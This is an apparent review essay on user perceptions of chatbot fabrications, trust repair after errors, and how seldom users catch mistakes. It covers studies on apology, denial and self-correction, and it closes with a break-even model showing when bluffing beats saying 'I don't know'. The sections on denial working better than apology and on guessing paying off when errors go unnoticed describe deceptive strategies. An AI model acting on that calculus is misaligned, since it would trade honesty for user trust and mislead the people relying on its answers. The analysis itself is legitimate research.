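Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people about what they consider bad behaviour by AI. Banks also showed them seven mock conversations with a chatbot, each designed to show a different moral violation. In the one about dishonesty, the chatbot gave a person planning a holiday in Hawaii tips about a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and a rare species of flying dog.

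Fifteen interviewees called this bad behaviour, four called it good, and nine had mixed or unclear views. Some of those with mixed views found the answer funny, or harmless because the user seemed to realise that it was untrue. Banks then sorted the interviewees' criticisms by theme:

| Criticism | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination: the claims were false, with no suggestion of intent | 19 |
| Consequences: the answer could endanger the user, waste money or erode trust | 14 |
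| Poor performance: the chatbot left things out or did not do its job | 10 |
| Deception: the chatbot lied, misled or failed to admit a known falsehood | 7 |

These are counts of mentions, and one person could make several, but Banks also lists who raised each theme. Eleven interviewees spoke of hallucination and five of deception, and all five also spoke of hallucination. The group that saw a lie therefore overlapped with the group that saw an error, and some interviewees described the same answer in both ways.

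The tips were so absurd that they probably seemed less like deception, since someone trying to fool a tourist wouldn't mention flying dogs. A believable but nonexistent hotel might have provoked more anger.

The same interviewees were quicker to see deceit when the chatbot appeared to have something to gain. In another conversation, it proposed a coin toss in which the user would have to donate to an AI welfare charity if they lost, and then it won three times in a row. Twenty of the 28 interviewees called this bad behaviour. The most common criticisms were trickery, cheating and manipulation, with 20 mentions. A fabricated holiday tip doesn't obviously benefit the chatbot, so people have less reason to suspect a motive.

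In the seven conversations, some interviewees blamed the developers. One said the AI was "looking out for its best interests", which "would come from whoever programmed it". Others blamed the user for asking a vague question.

Abstaining may also affect judgments of honesty, not only of competence. In the interviews, one participant said that there are things chatbots "cannot talk about" and that this can be a form of censorship. A user who suspects an assistant of withholding an answer may take "I don't know" as a lie.

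*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 computer engineering students at one university why language models hallucinate. Most of those who answered gave technical explanations, saying that models predict likely words, have gaps in their training data or do not verify what they produce. The word "hallucinate" in the question and the students' above-average knowledge of software made such explanations more likely.

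Several students nevertheless came close to the "bullshit" argument. One believed that ChatGPT "tells me an answer just for the sake of giving me an answer". Another wrote that the model "doesn't know and it has to give an answer". In these comments, the students describe a system that puts answering ahead of being right, but they don't accuse it of lying.

People with less technical knowledge may be more likely to see intent. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite earlier research by Rapp and colleagues, who found that novice users often took nonsensical replies as signs of independent behaviour rather than simple mistakes. No experiment from 2026 seems to have asked a broad sample of users whether an ordinary chatbot fabrication is a lie, so it is unclear how common each view is.

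### Four kinds of false answer

A wrong date is the easiest fabrication to excuse, because people misremember dates too and the answer doesn't show whether the assistant had any evidence for it. One respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues similarly said that ChatGPT "can make mistakes like a human". The case for an integrity violation is stronger when the user asked for the date only if the assistant knew it, as Kalai and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3, because a guess then goes against an explicit request.

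An invented citation is harder to see as a slip of memory. It usually combines an author, a title and a date into a source that doesn't exist, and people give sources so that others can check a claim. Readers who caught a human author doing this would probably suspect fraud. It can still be seen as incompetence in a language model, because the model learns the form of a citation and fills it in with plausible details, just as it does with a birthday. In the study by Shoufan and Esmaeil, nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about problems with AI answers concerned incorrect or non-existent sources. One student had asked for sources and received "fake ones that don't exist".

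A faulty citation can look like forged evidence if the court decision is invented, or like careless clerical work if the error came from formatting. Osler describes a court case of each kind. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the judge found made-up citations and quotations in the brief. In 2025, a law firm representing Anthropic used the company's own assistant, Claude, to format citations, and Claude introduced errors into them.

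A false claim to have checked a source is the closest of the four to an ordinary lie. The claim is about the assistant's own conduct, so a gap in its training data doesn't excuse it, and a log of its searches may show that it never opened the source. A person who made the same claim would almost certainly be lying, because people know whether they have just looked something up. An assistant may instead write "I checked" because careful answers in its training text often contain such phrases. The claim would then be another fabrication, but few users would think of this explanation.

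Researchers do not seem to have tested how users react when an assistant falsely claims to have checked an answer. The closest evidence is Kneer's experiment, in which participants readily called a robot a liar, but only after reading what it believed. A false claim to have checked could damage trust more than a wrong date, because it removes the user's reason to check the answer and casts doubt on every later assurance.

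An innocent mistake can start to look dishonest if the assistant insists on it when challenged. The chatbot in the Hawaii conversation seemed to do this when the user questioned its tips. One of Banks's interviewees said "it kind of sounds like it's gaslighting the user", and another felt it was making fun of them for asking.

Students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's study described similar behaviour as a technical fault, writing of assistants that got stuck in a loop or "kept digging deeper" after a wrong answer. Insisting is also the right response when the user is mistaken. Giving way doesn't prove that an assistant is honest either, since one student complained that an assistant adopted the student's own wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". But if the user has shown the assistant a reliable source with the correct date, it can no longer claim not to know the date, and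 repeating the wrong one is much harder to excuse as a mistake.

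## Whether apology, denial or correction restores trust

When a user exposes a fabrication, the assistant can apologise, deny it, avoid the question or correct the answer. These are forms of trust repair, which means words or actions intended to restore trust after a violation. How well they work depends on whether people blame the fabrication on incompetence or dishonesty, and on how easily they can check the facts.

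Kim and colleagues designed their tax accountant experiments to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. In some studies, people thought better of wrongdoers who apologised, while in others a politician accused of misconduct did better by denying it. An apology admits guilt but suggests that the person will do better in future. A denial doesn't suggest improvement, but it leaves open the possibility that the person did nothing wrong. Because people give more weight to one lie than to one mistake, the researchers expected apologies to work better after competence violations and denials after integrity violations.

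### An accusation without proof

In the filmed interview, the recruiter mentioned reports that the candidate had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Depending on the version, she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough or of understating the gains on purpose. The recruiter had no proof either way. The candidate then either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics at her old firm.

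The 200 students in the main experiment rated her only after this response, so the earlier ratings in the table come from the pilot study. All scales run from 1 to 7:

| Accusation | Stage | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to hire | Responsibilities given | Willingness to take risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Before accusation | 5.64 | 5.32 | 5.28 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Ignorance | After accusation | 2.68 | 3.51 | 3.26 | 2.40 | 2.43 |
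| Ignorance | After apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| Ignorance | After denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 | 3.04 | 3.28 |
| Intent | Before accusation | 5.57 | 5.11 | 4.84 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| Intent | After accusation | 3.68 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.15 |
| Intent | After apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.08 | 3.33 |
| Intent | After denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.55 | 3.65 |

On three of the five measures, the better response depended on the accusation. The standardised coefficient for this interaction was 0.44 for perceived integrity, 0.20 for willingness to hire and 0.14 for responsibilities. The interaction was not significant for perceived competence (−0.01) or willingness to take risks (0.08).

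Denial worked clearly better than apology when the accusation was of deliberate wrongdoing. When the accusation was of ignorance, apology had a narrower advantage. Compared with denial, it raised perceived integrity by about a point but willingness to hire by only a third of a point, which could easily be chance in groups of about 50. Students would give the candidate the same responsibilities whether she apologised or denied the accusation.

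Apologising for ignorance made the candidate look more honest but not more skilled. An assistant that apologises for a wrong date may likewise persuade the user that it is honest without removing doubts about its knowledge. Kox and colleagues found a similar pattern when a partner blamed its sensor.

Neither response repaired trust completely. Willingness to hire the candidate accused of ignorance fell from 5.28 to 3.26 in the pilot study and was 4.56 after an apology in the main experiment. This comparison is rough because different students gave the ratings in the two studies. Ratings were much higher after even the less suitable response than after the accusation alone, so part of the recovery may come from hearing any response from the candidate.

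### When the truth comes out

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed the films to 444 students and then gave them a ruling from the state accountancy board. The board had investigated the accusation and found the candidate either guilty or innocent. The students rated her after reading the ruling:

| Accusation | Response | Integrity if guilty | Integrity if innocent | Willingness to hire if guilty | Willingness to hire if innocent |
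|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 2.62 | 5.07 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Intent | Apology | 2.63 | 3.39 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Intent | Denial | 2.72 | 5.30 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

Lying about a mistake turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. A candidate who denied a mistake she had made out of ignorance received an integrity rating of 2.62, almost two points lower than if she had apologised and as low as the ratings of candidates guilty of deliberate wrongdoing.

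Lying did less damage to a candidate guilty of deliberate wrongdoing, because her integrity rating was very low whether she had apologised or denied it. Kim and colleagues warn that this gives dishonest people a reason to try a denial, since it helps if nobody proves the accusation and does little harm on most measures if somebody does. Willingness to hire was an exception, at 4.07 after an apology and 2.82 after a false denial.

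Unnecessary apologies could also reduce trust. A candidate whom the board later cleared of deliberate wrongdoing scored 3.39 for integrity if she had apologised for it, compared with 5.30 if she had denied it. An unnecessary apology for ignorance made little difference. An assistant that apologises whenever a user objects may therefore lose little trust by withdrawing a correct date, but the user may end up believing a wrong one.

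Whether the response was true mattered for all five measures across both kinds of accusation. The original pattern, in which apology worked better for accusations of incompetence and denial worked better for accusations of dishonesty, still appeared on every measure except perceived competence.

The wording of the ruling may have exaggerated the damage from denying ignorance. In both versions with a guilty ruling, the board found evidence of "malfeasance", a word that suggests wrongdoing more than a lack of knowledge. About a quarter of the students also gave a wrong answer to at least one of four questions about the accusation, response or ruling, so some had not understood the situation as the researchers intended.

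### Denying what the user can check

Denial worked best in these experiments when the accusation was unproven or false. It is poorly suited to a fabricated citation, which usually names a journal, volume and page numbers that the user can check. If the user finds a different article on those pages, an assistant that insists the citation is real has made a second false claim, which is harder to excuse than the first.

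Denial may still work when the evidence is strong but not conclusive. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) tested this with 282 students in Sweden in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. The students read newspaper articles accusing a fictitious Swedish energy company, Renergi, of bribing foreign officials to win contracts. In the version with weak evidence, investigations were under way and the alleged recipients denied taking money. In the version with strong evidence, hidden-camera footage showed an official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive.

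The company then either admitted the bribery and apologised or called the accusations groundless. Students rated it from 1 to 7:

| Evidence | Response | Integrity | Benevolence | Ability | Trusting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Apology | 2.44 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 2.42 |
| Weak | Denial | 3.59 | 3.22 | 4.06 | 3.14 |
| Strong | Apology | 2.43 | 2.79 | 3.71 | 2.46 |
| Strong | Denial | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.70 | 2.61 |

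Denial produced higher ratings for integrity and benevolence than apology even when the evidence was strong, although the researchers had expected apology to do better in that case. The two responses did not differ significantly on ability or trusting intentions.

This result seems to conflict with the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a false denial never did much better than an apology and often did far worse. The results probably differ because students did not regard the footage as proof. They rated the strength of the evidence 4.84 out of 7, whereas the accountancy board's ruling was conclusive. Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that Swedes may have found it hard to believe such an accusation against a Swedish company, or may have trusted the courts to punish a lie.

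A failed search for a citation may resemble the hidden-camera footage more than the board's ruling, because the article could exist but be missing from the search engine. An assistant that insists the article exists might therefore keep the user's trust for a while. But Fuoli and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, and they stress that a denial could do more harm in the long run. The user might also waste hours looking for the article or cite it in their own work.

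### Neither confirming nor denying

Organisations accused of wrongdoing often decline to comment. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, call this reticence. The accused party does respond, but only to state that it cannot or will not say whether the accusation is true.

They tested it in two experiments. In the first, 102 business students saw the interview with the tax accountant, who could now also reply that the matter was complex and should stay confidential. In the second, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about a chief executive who had asked employees to take a 10% pay cut. He had promised to take a similar cut by giving up some shares, but allegedly received them. According to the reports, he either had known he could not give them up or had not understood the terms. He apologised, denied receiving them, or said that legal issues prevented him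 from commenting.

Ferrin and colleagues combined the results for both kinds of accusation. In the table, the "better response" is an apology for incompetence or a denial of dishonesty, and the "worse response" is the reverse:

| Experiment | Measure (1–7) | Better response | Reticence | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | Integrity | 4.70 | 3.88 | 3.18 |
| Job candidate | Willingness to hire | 4.38 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
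| Job candidate | Willingness to take risks | 3.54 | 3.23 | 2.98 |
| Chief executive | Integrity | 3.77 | 3.04 | 3.13 |
| Chief executive | Willingness to take risks | 3.27 | 2.92 | 2.91 |

Reticence was usually no better than the worse of the other two responses. The one exception was the job candidate's integrity, for which it fell about halfway between them. Yet students did not generally see reticence as improper. Their median rating for the legitimacy and appropriateness of the chief executive's refusal to comment was 4.33, just above the midpoint, labeled "not sure".

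To explain this, Ferrin and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it and reject it only if they later have the time and a reason. On this account, people keep believing an accusation unless the response gives them a reason not to. A denial gives them reason to doubt that the person is guilty and an apology gives them reason to expect better conduct, while reticence does neither.

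An assistant without a search tool might respond to a challenge with "I can't verify whether that article exists". That may be true, and it would have been a reasonable abstention in place of the citation, but after the challenge it may sound evasive. The comparison with the experiments is imperfect because the accountant and the chief executive knew what they had done, while an assistant may not be able to tell whether it invented a source. It can still withdraw the citation and advise the user not to rely on it, which the reticent people in the experiments never did.

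### Robots that apologise

It is uncertain whether the pattern for apology and denial extends to machines. *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, a master's thesis (Zhang, 2021), cites one experiment that found the same pattern with a robot and two studies outside robotics that contradict it. In one, eBay buyers found a plain apology more believable than a denial whether the violation concerned competence or integrity. In the other, a study of privacy breaches, apology worked better for every type of violation.

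Zhang's online experiment, with 743 observations, used three kinds of robot failure based on types of programming error. After each failure, the robot apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied responsibility, or did not try to repair trust. Both the type of failure and the response affected trust. But participants did not separate competence from integrity as clearly as people do when judging one another, and theories of how people assign blame explained only part of the results.

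Advice to apologize for incompetence but deny dishonesty is harder to apply if users do not clearly distinguish the two in a machine's errors. A user may see both in one fabricated citation, so the assistant cannot choose its response by the type of error. An apology is also safer than a denial because the user may later find proof of the fabrication.

Results for robot apologies are mixed too. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviews earlier experiments and counts three in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. This may be because people differ in how much of a mind they attribute to a robot. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a later experiment by the same two researchers, in which apologies worked better when people thought the robot could feel emotion, and explanations worked better when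 they thought it had intentions.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. In a 2023 experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. Wadley reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that none of the four responses had fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes.

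The responses may still have restored some trust, even if they did not restore it fully. The finding also does not show that three errors is a threshold for chatbots, because a user may see a robot's three mistakes on one task as a pattern more readily than an assistant's three fabrications on different subjects several weeks apart. But people who use an assistant every day have many chances to catch it fabricating, so a response that works only for the first error would soon lose its value.

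### Apologies for an invented citation

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot apologies for a fabricated citation. They showed 162 participants conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice asked for a reference on mindfulness and productivity, looked up the article the chatbot gave her and found it did not seem to exist.

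Participants then chose between two apologies at a time, from three types:

| Type of apology | What the chatbot said about the fabricated citation |
|---|---|
| Rote | It said only that it was sorry. |
| Explanatory | It said that it made mistakes because it generated answers from patterns in its training data, without checking them. |
| Empathic | It said that inaccurate citations could cause frustration, wasted time and doubts about academic honesty. |

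Two other conversations followed the same format. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking because it overlooked a time zone. In the other, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.

Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies. They clearly favoured these for the booking error, but preferred empathic apologies for the gender bias. Explanatory apologies ranked first for the fabricated citation, but the preference was not statistically significant. The largest difference, between explanatory and rote apologies, had a p-value of 0.040, above the threshold of 0.017 (corrected for three comparisons).

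Users may have found the explanation for a fabrication less appealing because it gave them a reason to expect another fabrication. A chatbot that overlooked a time zone can avoid that mistake next time, but the chatbot that fabricated had generated everything it said without checking, including the new citation it gave right after apologizing. Across the three conversations, about 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said the explanation made the chatbot less credible, and 12% objected to excuses or blame-shifting.

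Participants also said they would trust the chatbot's next answer less after a fabrication than after the booking error. They were not significantly angrier about the fabrication or less willing to use the chatbot again. In comments about the fabrication, about 20% said their trust would depend on the chatbot's future performance, 20% accepted that chatbots have limitations, 18% expressed distrust and 15% planned to change how they used the chatbot.

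The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not how much trust each one restored. Every apology came with a real article to replace the fabricated one, and Alice always thanked the chatbot without checking the new article, although the first had given her reason to. Participants were watching someone else's conversation, so the fabrication had not wasted their own time. Ashktorab and colleagues did not compare the apologies with a denial. They included a chatbot that insisted on its mistake, but only to check whether participants were paying attention.

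### Correcting an error before the user notices

An assistant can also admit an error before anyone challenges it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested this with Drew, a chatbot that made friendly small talk about subjects such as favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew falsely claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't sleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, and then the small talk resumed.

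A correction came next, from one of three sources. Drew corrected itself, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim, or participants read the correction on a webpage. The researchers recruited 120 people, 40 for each group, but the reported statistics correspond to 102. The results were as follows:

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim (points) |
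|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but participants rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise when it corrected itself. Some saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty or of an ability to learn. When Dr. Kerry made the correction, one participant came to see Drew's earlier friendliness as a trick, saying it had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

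Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction (a correlation of 0.38). This link did not appear when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the webpage. The difference between the groups was only just significant, so a larger experiment needs to confirm it.

In Sen and Lee's experiment, participants trusted Drew more when Drew corrected the error than when someone else did. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the false belief without damaging Drew's credibility, but their experiment does not establish this, because participants rated Drew only once, at the end, and everyone received a correction. Before the error, they might have rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 or at 6.5.

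Even that difference may not be entirely because Drew admitted an error. When Drew corrected itself, it asked participants about their reasoning and discussed the evidence with them. In the other groups, it had no chance to respond to the correction. An apology from Drew after Dr. Kerry spoke might have reduced the difference.

Both false claims were also common misconceptions, so participants could easily assume that Drew had picked them up from an unreliable source. They might have been less forgiving if Drew had admitted to inventing an article.

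Neither experiment directly compares a correction that an assistant volunteers with one it makes after a complaint. Drew spoke before participants showed any sign of noticing the error, whereas Alice's chatbot apologised only after she caught it. The experiments also used different measures, so their results cannot show which kind of correction is better.

Still, there is good reason to expect a volunteered correction to earn more trust. Nearly any chatbot can apologise once a user complains, so an apology is weak evidence of reliability. To volunteer a correction, an assistant has to find the error itself, which suggests that it checks its answers.

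The earlier example of the abstainer and the guesser shows how much this could matter. The abstainer made 4 errors and the guesser 22. If both kinds always apologise when caught, an apology leaves the chance that the assistant is the abstainer at 15%, the same as after any exposed error. Now suppose that the abstainer finds and corrects half of its errors before the user does, while the guesser corrects only 5%:

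P(abstainer | volunteered correction) = (4 × 0.5) ÷ (4 × 0.5 + 22 × 0.05) ≈ 65%

With the same invented numbers, the chance falls to about 9% if the user has to point out the error. A volunteered correction would raise it above the 50% the user started with, so the assistant would have more trust than before the error. Sen and Lee cite a study in which people similarly rated agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none.

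The benefit of volunteering corrections depends on reliable assistants correcting themselves more often than unreliable ones. If developers trained every assistant to volunteer corrections at random, or to make a trivial slip and then fix it, users would have no reason to be reassured by them. A volunteered correction also draws attention to an error that the user might never have noticed. Sen and Lee's experiment cannot show how much trust an assistant loses by revealing such an error, because it had no group that received no correction.

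### Whether an apology helps without better performance

An apology can help after a single error even if nothing else changes. Students rated the accountant who apologised for her ignorance higher on integrity before she had filed another tax return. But her apology worked partly as a promise, and the students never saw whether she kept it. An assistant's users soon find out whether it keeps such a promise, because they ask it more questions.

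Apologising in a conversation does not retrain the model. The assistant may avoid repeating the same false citation while the exchange is still in its context, but it remains just as likely to fabricate when someone else asks a similar question. If it promises a user to be more careful and then fabricates again, that user has also seen it break a promise.

Research on robots suggests that performance affects trust more than words do. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* reports earlier findings that a robot's performance predicts trust better than any other factor. Sen and Lee cite research in which demonstrating a system's improvement raised trust above its initial level, whereas words alone did not fully restore trust after repeated errors.

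Better performance may not be enough either. The bettors studied by Dhuliawala and colleagues kept their stakes low after the system recovered, but nobody had told them the fault was over. According to Wadley, Esterwood warns that people may not give a robot the chance to show that it has improved. An apology could help by persuading users to give the assistant that chance, especially if it describes a change they can see. For example, an assistant that has invented a citation could start linking to every article it mentions.

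An apology that restores trust can harm the user if the assistant's performance stays the same. In the example with the abstainer and the guesser, an exposed error should lower the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 86% to 80%. If either kind of assistant would have made the same apology, the apology gives the user no reason to raise that estimate. A user who returns to 86% because of it trusts the assistant too much.

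## How often fabrications are noticed, and when bluffing pays

An assistant needs to repair trust only if users notice an error, and many errors go unnoticed. Users see every abstention but only some fabrications, so the average loss of trust from fabricating depends on both how often they notice and how much trust they then lose. Suppose users lose nine times as much trust when they notice a fabrication as when the assistant abstains, but they notice only one fabrication in ten. Fabricating would then reduce trust less on average than abstaining (9 × 0.1 = 0.9 times as much), even before counting the trust the assistant gains from unnoticed fabrications.

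### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is right without looking anything up. Each of the 122 participants read 40 answers, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

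Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

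In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. They could tell more reliably when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when "I am not sure" introduced an answer to which the model gave a low probability. But their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who went against the model were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

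The researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Current models make fewer errors on questions like these, but users don't necessarily notice a larger share of them, because people who rarely encounter errors have less reason to look for them.

Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the truth gave their assistants little advantage. In their first experiment, the assistants persuaded 76% of participants on the last question when arguing for a true answer and 82% when arguing for a false one, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all four experiments, true claims were more persuasive only when participants already felt very confident of their own answer. This gives people who use an assistant little protection, since they mostly ask about things they don't know.

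### Links and warnings

A link gives users an easy way to check an answer, but it can also reassure them enough that they don't bother. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 adults in the United States real answers from Google's AI search on nine subjects, including vaccines, taxes and gun control. Different groups saw the same text with different additions, and rated on a 7-point scale how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was:

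| Change to the answer | Effect on trust (points) |
|---|---|
| Links to sources, compared with no links | +0.09 |
| One link broken or irrelevant, compared with all links valid | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highlighting of certain or doubtful passages, compared with none | −0.16 |
| Only doubtful passages highlighted, compared with both kinds | −0.34 |

Links raised trust by the same amount whether or not they were all valid. People in the group with links made only about one extra click for every three answers, so most of them probably never opened the links. They spent the most time on the first answer they saw, yet those whose first answer contained an invalid link trusted that answer no less.

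The effect of links was small, and the researchers replaced only one link in each altered answer. People might react differently if every source were invented. Still, a false link is one of the easiest fabrications to check, because it takes only one click, and there was no sign that participants noticed the false links.

Highlighting reduced trust, and the last two rows of the table suggest that most of the loss came from answers in which only the doubtful passages stood out. Everyone sees a warning, as they would an abstention, so it lowers trust among all users, while a bad link lowers trust only among those who click on it.

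### Checking depends on the user

Other people often check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

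Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether participants checked its answers. They were less likely to check if they trusted chatbots more, and somewhat more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

The researchers measured trust after the questions, so the link between trust and checking could run either way. Some participants may have checked because they distrusted chatbots, and others may have come to distrust them because checking revealed errors. Participants also knew the extension was recording their browsing, and they could earn a small reward for accuracy, so they probably checked more than they would at home.

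Checking did not always expose an error either. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers, although consulting other AI tools did. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm them. A wrong birthday copied from one website to another would be just as hard to catch.

Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that added emojis and friendly remarks, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral version.

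If trust does reduce checking, it can sustain itself, because a user who checks less finds fewer errors and so has less reason to lose trust. One exposed fabrication could break this cycle by prompting the user to check later answers, which would make further fabrications more likely to be caught.

### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

People who realise they don't know something have a reason to check what an assistant tells them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that having an AI answer available can remove that doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got almost all of these questions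 wrong.

The share of "I don't know" responses, including blanks and random typing, fell sharply in every experiment:

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

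In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask for the advice. In the last, it appeared automatically, with much the same result.

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly, so the AI's advice must have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

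Where money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These stakes made them somewhat less likely to ask for advice and more accurate when they had access to it. In the third experiment, for instance, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

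Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the model would get wrong, and participants had no way of knowing this. Following the advice was not foolish if they assumed that the AI was usually right. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered the same questions correctly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often AI misleads people, but they show how readily people accept a false answer when they have no feedback.

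Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured acceptance more directly. They gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let about two-thirds of them consult a chatbot. The researchers had set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

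When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it solved 32% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. Those with access were also more confident overall. The chatbot's errors should have been easier to catch than an invented birthday, because participants could work out the answer themselves.

Incentives and feedback helped people reject wrong advice. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the same researchers ran a later experiment in which they offered some participants 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. Those participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among the others.

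### A break-even rule for guessing

Guessing can earn more trust than abstaining if users notice few enough errors. The following illustration works out how few. It uses five quantities:

- *g* is the trust an assistant gains when a user accepts an answer, whether true or false.
- *a* is the trust it loses by abstaining.
- *f* is the trust it loses when a user exposes a fabrication.
- *p* is the chance that a guess is right.
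- *d* is the chance that the user notices if it is wrong.

A right guess gains *g*. A wrong one also gains *g* if it goes unnoticed, but costs *f* if the user notices. The expected change in trust from guessing is therefore:

pg + (1 − p)[(1 − d)g − df] = g − (1 − p)d(g + f)

Abstaining always changes trust by −*a*. Guessing does better when:

(1 − p)d < (g + a) ÷ (g + f)

The left side is the share of guesses that end up as exposed errors. Solving for *p* gives the accuracy that a guess needs:

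p > 1 − (g + a) ÷ [d(g + f)]

Suppose an accepted answer gains one unit of trust, an abstention costs one and an exposed fabrication costs nine. The table shows the break-even point for different rates of noticing, and what would happen to 100 guesses at that point:

| Chance that the user notices an error (*d*) | Break-even chance of being right (*p*) | Right guesses | Unnoticed errors | Exposed errors |
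|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

In every row, users accept 80 answers, which gain 80 units of trust, and expose 20 errors, which lose 180. The net loss is 100 units, the same as for 100 abstentions. With these numbers, guessing leaves the assistant with more trust than abstaining as long as users expose fewer than 20 errors per 100 guesses. If they notice less than a fifth of errors, this is true even when every guess is wrong.

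A guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, so bluffing loses less trust on average than admitting ignorance if users notice fewer than 40% of errors. A guessed birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so bluffing loses less trust only if users notice about 20% of errors or fewer.

Shaw and Nave's results can serve as a rough estimate of *d*. If users notice 20% of errors, almost any guess is worth making. If they notice 42%, as participants with bonuses and feedback did, a guess needs about a 52% chance of being right to be worth making. But these figures measure how often participants rejected wrong answers, and some may have preferred their own solution without being sure that the chatbot was wrong. Participants also rejected 7% of the chatbot's right answers.

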